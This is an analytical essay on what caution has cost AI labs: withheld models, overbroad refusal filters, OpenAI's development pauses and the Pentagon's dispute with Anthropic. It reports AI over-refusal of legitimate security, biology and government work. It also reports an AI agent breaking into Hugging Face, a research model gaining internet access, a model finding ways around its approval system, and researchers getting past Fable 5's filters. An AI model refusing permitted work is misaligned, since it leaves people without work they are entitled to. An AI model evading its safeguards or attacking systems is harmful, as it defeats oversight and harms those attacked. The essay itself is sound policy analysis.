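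OpenAI lost little commercially, because it had no product to sell and was only deciding when to give the model away. Critics did accuse it of seeking publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a 2026 newsletter article, makes the same complaint about OpenAI's release strategy and Anthropic's more recent caution. The episode mainly shows how little time a lab can gain by withholding a model. Outsiders needed about six months to reproduce this one, and OpenAI had made their work easier by publishing a description of its method.

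Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 probably cost far more. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Amodei has since said that waiting was commercially expensive and probably gave away the lead in consumer AI. In a 2024 profile of the company, Time put the likely cost in the billions of dollars.

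Nobody can measure that cost, because it depends on how a chatbot that Anthropic didn't launch would have done. Anthropic was much smaller then and might not have been able to serve a free product to millions of people. But if an early release had even a one in five chance of winning the position that ChatGPT won, the expected loss would be a fifth of that position's value, which could still be billions of dollars.

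OpenAI gained from Anthropic's delay, but Anthropic had made no public promise to wait, so OpenAI had none to exploit. Rivals did not know that Anthropic was holding back. The Atlantic reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If that is right, holding back hurt Anthropic without making OpenAI less hurried. A public announcement might have removed OpenAI's reason to hurry, or OpenAI might have taken it as a sign that the market was open.

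### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. The model reproduced known software flaws and wrote working attacks on them on the first attempt in 83.1 percent of cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic gave it to about 50 organizations so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Google, a competitor, announced that it could offer the model to selected Google Cloud customers.

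OpenAI responded within a week. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it said it would open its own program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, who would have to verify their identities.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations chosen by Anthropic |
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders in the highest tiers of OpenAI's program |
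| Late April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards against hacking |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, with fewer safeguards |
| June 2 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organizations |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with cybersecurity and biology requests going to a weaker model |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | The public, who could now use it to find software flaws but not to write attacks on them |

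OpenAI promoted its looser terms as an advantage. It wrote that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", a criticism that could apply to Anthropic's list of chosen partners. But OpenAI also kept its most permissive models from the public, so it adopted part of Anthropic's restriction while competing on looser terms. OpenAI had started its program in February, so the program was not simply a reaction to Mythos.

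It is harder than it first appeared to say how close OpenAI had come. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, gave both companies' models a set of expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of them and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but The Decoder noted that the gap was within the margin of error. In a simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. A customer Anthropic had turned away could apparently get much the same capability from OpenAI after about 16 days.

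However, those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests and put the version that Anthropic's partners received roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. That would make Anthropic's lead about four or five months, although the seven-month estimate alone has an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. The lead was in writing attacks, and Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, which most defenders need to do first.

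OpenAI had a weaker substitute on sale almost immediately, but Anthropic may not have lost much business to it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* argues that Anthropic had little to lose by withholding the model while it was ahead. Its existing models remained on sale, and it had often given access to the most valuable customers for a hacking model, such as large software companies. Anthropic released most of the new model's other abilities to the public as Fable 5 after nine weeks. Withholding a model would hurt a second-place lab more, because the customers it turned away could get a better one from the leader.

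OpenAI also had an easier time with governments. In late April it was briefing US agencies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners on its cyber model, while the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation complicated Anthropic's rollout, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). That advantage came from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses, so Anthropic would have faced the same obstacle even if it had released Mythos Preview to everyone. The National Security Agency was testing the model despite the designation.

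**The length of the head start** depends on which rival you count. At the launch, Axios reported an estimate that other companies would release similar models in 6 to 18 months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had about six months before open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, caught up at finding bugs (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many others to match it within 6 to 12 months.

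Those forecasts look reasonable so far. The Decoder reported AISI's finding that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best Claude model of February on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. That is a lag of about four months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described the successor, GLM-5.3, as close to American models. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, significantly below the latest frontier models. These companies were catching up before Anthropic withheld anything. The restriction may even have slowed them a little, since a lab can't train its own model on the answers of one it can't query.

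Anthropic never committed to withholding the model for a fixed time or until a stated test was met. On June 2 it wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Fable 5 anyway, by sending nearly every request in the dangerous fields to an older model. A promise to wait for precise safeguards would have prevented that release. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for them would have delayed it by weeks or months.

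### Users who met a refusal

Anthropic released Fable 5 with broad filters that refused some users, rather than delaying the model for everyone. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it knowingly blocked almost all biology questions at launch, including harmless ones, because a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. Someone asking about a blood test would get an answer from a weaker model.

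Security researchers had a worse problem, because defending a computer system often requires the same material as attacking one. The clearest case came in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

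Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a second reason to prefer GLM-5.2: no stolen passwords or other sensitive data had to leave the company. Hugging Face might therefore have wanted to run a model itself even if the commercial ones had cooperated. It also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards. Z.ai earned no usage fees from work that Hugging Face ran on its own machines, but it got good publicity. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month later, it presented the model as a tool for defenders and offered to scan open-source software for bugs.

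Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A security practitioner told SecurityBrief US that Fable 5's filters stopped legitimate work far more often than the 5 percent Anthropic had reported. Common terms in defensive work were enough to trigger the filters.

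This evidence is anecdotal and comes from the people most likely to run into the filters, and we can't tell from it how many customers left. A count of customers may also miss much of the switching. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on Claude and moves only its blocked security work, 5 percent of the total, to another model. Anthropic loses $5,000 a month but keeps the customer. The loss is much larger if the company's engineers prefer to use one tool for everything and move the other 95 percent too. But many companies are happy to use several tools, which is why Perla's business exists.

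The complaints reached Washington. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He mentioned a single developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 security bugs after American models refused. The argument is reasonable for tasks that a freely available model performs equally well, because a refusal then inconveniences defenders without stopping attackers. It doesn't apply to tasks on which Kimi K3 was still well behind.

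Anthropic loosened its filters within three months. In August it cut biology interventions by about 85 percent, mainly on everyday health questions and schoolwork. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the company's new cybersecurity filters blocked 60 percent fewer harmless requests, which would bring a 5 percent rate down to 2 percent. Part of this drop came from better filters and part from a policy change that let the public use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic presented the changes as a response to customer feedback.

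Customers' complaints probably sped this up, but Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve the filters over time. The percentages also overstate how much it gave up. Fable 5.1 still sent requests to a weaker model if they were for penetration testing, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledged in its safety documentation that Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable Claude model.

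Anthropic moved toward OpenAI's approach to professional users. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a program that lets vetted defenders use some models with weaker filters, and says access to Mythos-class models will follow. By September, both companies were relying more on checking who the user was.

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on how much it would help people develop advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible but kept them, according to Fortune (2026). Users seem to have objected most strongly to getting a worse answer without being told.

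Sales figures would not easily show how much business Anthropic lost because of the refusals. The company cut the price of typical work by about 25 percent on the same day it relaxed the cybersecurity filters, and the US government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 for part of June. If customers came back in September, it might have been because of the lower price, the better model or the drop in refusals.

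### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face also led OpenAI to stop some of its own work, because the agent that broke in turned out to be running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives this as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

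OpenAI first cut off models in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened its defenses and tested them with attacks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, as was much other work on Astra. Research elsewhere in the company and work on customer products continued.

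The framework required safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, so OpenAI was partly keeping a published promise. But any company whose software had broken into another firm would probably have stopped to find out why. The framework didn't say how long to stop. OpenAI paused for two weeks in response to particular faults, and it could restart each piece of work as soon as it judged the fault repaired.

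OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of that size. The new monitoring system could cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company said it would not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Unlike the two-week pause, this expense recurs every month, which gives a rival without similar monitoring a continuing advantage.

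AISI's figures give a rough idea of how far a pause sets a lab back. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lab that made no progress for two weeks would fall about 7 percent behind on that measure. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it should have fallen behind by less, unless the rest of its work depended on the part it stopped.

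Anthropic did not join the pause, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. It released Fable 5.1 on September 1, while Astra was still unreleased. Axios reported that Gavin Baker, an investor, called this "quite a flex". There had been rumors that OpenAI would release Astra earlier in the summer, so OpenAI may have lost some attention and sales by delaying. Anthropic gained from the timing, but it must have started work on Fable 5.1 long before the pause, and there is no sign that it sped up because OpenAI had slowed down.

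Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he hoped the whole industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Less than three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, OpenAI again paused work, halting all training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and said that frontier training now runs with no live internet connection. This pause covered more work than the one in August but lasted only 11 days, and it too followed a specific failure. OpenAI has also described pausing internal use of a model designed for very long tasks after the model found ways around its approval system. It rebuilt the safeguards before resuming use. Such pauses are starting to look routine at AI labs.

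Customers would hardly notice an 11-day halt in training, because the products they use stay the same. Any effect on revenue would come months later, when the next model arrives 11 days late. Suppose a lab's revenue normally grows by 4 percent a month, give or take 3 points, and the delay costs it a third of one month's growth, or about 1.3 percent. That loss would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. A lack of visible damage would therefore rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss, and it would be very weak evidence about the effects of a year-long pause.

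Rivals also had almost no warning. The press had learned by August 10 that OpenAI had halted some internal work, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website. But the company explained the two-week pause only afterward, so competitors could not have moved a product launch or courted worried customers in advance. Late in 2026, Anthropic announced a delay to its latest model and said in advance that it would last six weeks. That makes it a slightly better test, but it is too recent to have produced any results.

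OpenAI has since tried to get other labs to adopt similar safety measures. It said in its policy newsletter that it had asked California to amend SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI safety, to require developers to monitor their models during training. Other labs would then have to pay for monitoring much like the system OpenAI has already built. OpenAI also wants international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

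## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage restrictions

Anthropic had much less control over its dispute with the Pentagon than a lab has over a delay to its own model, which it can end whenever it likes. This was because the Pentagon could respond to Anthropic's refusal by issuing legal orders as well as by buying from someone else. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. Lin ruled for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the facts she relied on.

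### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later offered them Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under looser rules than those for its commercial customers. By January 2026 the military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic kept two prohibitions throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

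Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction, so they worked only if the military chose to honor its contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the system could not block anything.

The Pentagon seemed untroubled by Anthropic's usage restrictions for a long time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years.

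The dispute began that fall, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

From December to March, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He doubted Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons and raised the risk that it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. Several times he offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin found these private exchanges consistently respectful.

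The two sides were less polite in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI-powered surveillance and weapons in democracies, and he repeated his views to the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause, and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. Lin later pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February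 26.

### The president's order and the two designations

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have made a firm with one small Pentagon contract choose between the military and Anthropic, even if its dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with defense.

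The formal paperwork followed on March 3, under two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one is a narrow 2011 statute for protecting the defense supply chain, while the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, applies across federal procurement. Challenges under the second law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

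Michael was still negotiating after Hegseth had signed. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal, and the department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

On March 26, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2011 law. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

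### The government's case

Anthropic accepts the first premise of the department's argument, that a language model does not always do what its makers intended. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A supplier with strong views about how the military should use its model adds a second source of uncertainty.

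Michael set out that worry in a four-page memo on March 2, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. He later said Anthropic had told the department in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A ship's crew with two minutes to decide whether its defenses may fire on a swarm of drones without a human approving each shot would not have time to make that call.

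He could also point to two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor's use of Claude after a sensitive military operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court linked this incident to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

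Testing reduces the risk of an unexpected refusal but can't remove it. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000. Testers who try 200 scenarios have an 82 percent chance of seeing no refusals. An operation that relies on 500 requests has a 39 percent chance of having at least one wrongly refused. The department must also keep adopting new versions to match its adversaries, and Anthropic decides how to train each one.

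A separate argument appeals to democracy. Congress and the president decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can replace them, but nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, the strictest supplier would limit what the military could do, even if its product were several layers down in a contractor's software. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of technology on which the military depends.

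### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered the technical argument with evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once the military has installed it. An installed model does not change by itself, and a new version has to pass tests by the department and its cloud providers before anyone can use it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and by the summer it had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It also conceded in Lin's court that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model.

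Neither incident was as alarming as Michael suggested. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even carelessness. As for the military operation, Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use it had questioned, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

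The "any lawful use" clause would also have done little to prevent unexpected refusals, because these depend on how the lab has trained the model rather than on what the customer may ask. A supplier that signed the clause could still deliver a model that unexpectedly refuses one in 1,000 requests.

The remaining fear was that Anthropic would secretly build its views into a future version of its model. This is the government's best technical point, because a company that strongly objects to a use has more reason than its rivals to train a model to resist it. But the department had no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to. A company planning to sabotage its product would also have done better to sign the clause and keep quiet than to announce its objections in advance.

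The two sides were closer on the democratic argument than their language suggested. Anthropic already accepted the department's authority over military decisions, but it did not accept that refusing to supply a particular service made it a threat to the country.

### How two courts reached opposite results

Lin ruled on August 27, 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

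| Question | San Francisco court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The president's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2011 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Meaning of supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone that could deny a product's function, whatever the motive |
| Main cause of the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
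| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Permissible because of urgency |
| Milder alternatives | The department did not show that it had considered any | The department could choose a clean break |

The apparent disagreement about the meaning of supply chain risk comes partly from differences between the statutes. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Under the broader law, it held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's function by training it, and that the company's good intentions were irrelevant. On installed models, it said that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

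The judges disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning, which rests mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the department hired it in 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, and noted that even in the insulting post, Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose.

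Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. The department had already worked with Anthropic under the two restrictions for two years. She found no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public, and the punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which would be irrelevant if the department was worried only about the contract.

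Each judge showed that the cause the other favored had existed for years without leading to a designation. The general demand for the clause, Anthropic's final refusal of it, and the public quarrel were all new in early 2026. The refusal and the quarrel came at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from the dates which one led to the designation.

The legal tests also differed. Once Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Katsas's version of the test required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. A judge who thought the evidence on causation was evenly balanced could therefore rule for Anthropic under Lin's test and against it under Katsas's.

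Lin also had to explain much harsher measures. A contract dispute could plausibly explain why the military would remove a supplier from its own systems, but it is a much weaker explanation for a ban at the Treasury or an order that contractors cut off unrelated business. Both courts could be partly right, if the refusal caused the exclusion and the public quarrel broadened the punishment.

One of Lin's arguments was weaker. Government lawyers said the department worried that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing on February 27 would not have saved the company. But Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare Anthropic if it signed, and the department could have had this worry without acting on it.

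### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not apply. The law's definition of a supply chain risk lists "manipulate" alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read "manipulate" to mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. She did not think this covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. That settled the case for her, so she did not decide whether the government had retaliated against speech.

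Her reading would preserve a useful distinction for labs between openly refusing a use, which gives the military a chance to buy elsewhere, and hiding a flaw, which does not. Under the majority's reading, openness does not protect a supplier from designation. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for important parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's record points to a different kind of threat. On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors,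 even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. In its main brief, Anthropic (2026) had told the court that it received one of the March 3 documents only on March 19. The majority considered any error in the notice harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June.

The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose if the court agrees to rehear the case.

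For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic has therefore lost the Pentagon as a customer after refusing its demands, but has so far avoided most of the wider punishment.

### What OpenAI and other rivals did

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's post. OpenAI and the Pentagon said they had agreed on a "safety layer." In an internal memo that The Information published on March 4, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about the issues. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since he had just lost the customer, but his complaint raises a real enforcement problem.

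A safety layer is software that checks what a model is asked or what it answers. If OpenAI's could block a lawful military request, it would create much the same danger the department feared from Anthropic, that an AI system might refuse during an operation. If it could not, OpenAI would have to rely on the military to keep its word, as Anthropic had under its own contract. A clause that forbids only illegal uses is weaker still, because Anthropic objected partly that the law allowed too much surveillance. A supplier could enforce firmer limits by running the model itself and monitoring the military's use, but this would give it even more of the control that officials objected to.

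Other labs also made it easier to punish Anthropic. Several had already agreed to looser safeguards for the Pentagon, so Hegseth could plausibly say he had alternatives, which made his threat to drop Anthropic much more credible.

OpenAI gained a deal as Anthropic lost one, but the promise may not explain all of that gain. The department was buying from several labs, so OpenAI might have signed an agreement even if Anthropic had accepted the clause. The clearest recorded gain by a competitor is smaller. One of Anthropic's partners, which paid it several million dollars a year, switched to another company's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Lin did not name the model in the order, but a rival took business that Anthropic would probably have kept without the dispute.

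Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, 38 people from major AI companies argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI. Their support does not commit their employers to anything, but it suggests that the refusal improved Anthropic's standing with people it might want to hire.

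TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations also filed in support. Their members had a practical reason, because many sell to the government and could face similar treatment. Other supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Smith & Wesson had no comparable support from its industry when its customers turned against it. This may be partly because Anthropic's peers feared the precedent, while other gun makers feared having to make the same deal as Smith & Wesson.

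### What the refusal cost

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the agreement's annual value. Most of the loss would have come from other customers leaving, either because the government told them to or because they were afraid to stay.

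More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, and investors asked similar questions. Trade associations told the court that contractors had ended contracts and frozen partnerships. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services also quickly began to cut off Claude, although their work had little to do with autonomous weapons.

But the forecast of billions in losses assumed that all the measures would stay in force, and Lin suspended most of them after four weeks. Reuters reports that Anthropic has since said the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. Anthropic made that claim during a lawsuit, and the individual losses described in Lin's order are much smaller. Anthropic was very unsure how much revenue it would lose from defense contractors and other customers connected to the department, and estimated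 between 50 and 100 percent.

Government lawyers pointed to reports from April and June 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. The reports show that Anthropic survived the dispute, though it might otherwise have grown faster. Anthropic was also offering better models by then, so the growth is weak evidence that customers were rewarding it for refusing.

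At $20 a month per subscriber, Anthropic would need about 420,000 new subscribers for a year to replace $100 million in revenue, and more than 8 million to replace $2 billion. Public support could therefore plausibly make up for the contract, but would have had much more trouble making up for a boycott by every military contractor. These estimates ignore the cost of serving the extra users.

Sympathy also has little influence on the customers most at risk. A cautious contractor's manager may admire Anthropic and still remove Claude, even if the legal threat is uncertain, because keeping it could endanger a much larger government contract. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

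Anthropic was better protected because it had a model that officials wanted. After it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the White House discussed working with the company, and NASA and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. But in early September Michael said that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. A lab with an ordinary model would have had less to offer the rest of the government.

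### Whether private or built-in limits would have fared better

Anthropic would probably have lost the contract even if it had said nothing publicly. The department already knew about the two restrictions because they were in the terms it had accepted, and Hegseth's January order also applied to suppliers that had made no public statements.

It is less clear that a lab would have received the designation if it had refused without making public statements. Government lawyers told Lin that the department would have seen the same risk in that case, and Katsas's account supports them. But in a memo written before the lawsuit, Michael said that Anthropic's conduct in the press had made the risk worse. The memo is better evidence of what officials were thinking than an argument their lawyers made afterward. Michael's optimistic email of March 4 also suggests that private talks might have produced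 a compromise.

Publicity explains the president's order and the boycott better than it explains the other measures. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, which works only if other suppliers can see it. If officials valued making an example of Anthropic enough to accept the loss of Claude, even a credible promise could not have deterred them. The publicity also made it harder for the government to back down, since Hegseth had announced that his decision was final.

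A lab can't count on keeping such a dispute private, though. In January and February, reporters relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Hegseth made his position public. Amodei and Michael complained about the coverage. By the time Amodei published his refusal, newspapers had covered the dispute for weeks, and the Pentagon had already threatened the designation in its ultimatum.

Anthropic's public identity may have mattered more than its final statement. The company told the court that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company that had never made such claims could have accepted the clause with less damage to its reputation. Anthropic's commitment therefore probably made it more likely to refuse the clause and suffer the consequences, without making the government less likely to demand it.

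Building the limits into Claude would have made them easier to enforce but harder to defend. If Anthropic had disclosed them, the department could have tested for them, demanded a version without them and bought from a competitor when Anthropic refused. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies directly to disclosed limits, since the court treats training as a way to manipulate what a model will do. If Anthropic had hidden the limits, it would have done what Michael accused it of being able to do, and it could no longer have relied on Henderson's argument that it had been honest and upfront.

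The CDC incident shows that officials do not always treat a refusal as sabotage. When Claude turned down some requests, the agency and Anthropic found and fixed the cause. But Anthropic was willing to remove the refusals. A lab that refused to retrain its model would soon have the same argument with officials that Anthropic had with the Pentagon, over who decides how the model is used.

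## Export controls, release approval and the White House accord

The Pentagon punished Anthropic after the company refused a contract term. Three months later, in June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, citing a different concern, that people might use one of them for hacking. Less than two weeks after that, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, although OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon. The two companies should have fared very differently that month if officials press labs because of their promises, but much the same if officials react to what models can do.

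### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service, found a way past Fable 5's filters, and that Amazon's chief executive discussed it with the White House by phone. The Decoder reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

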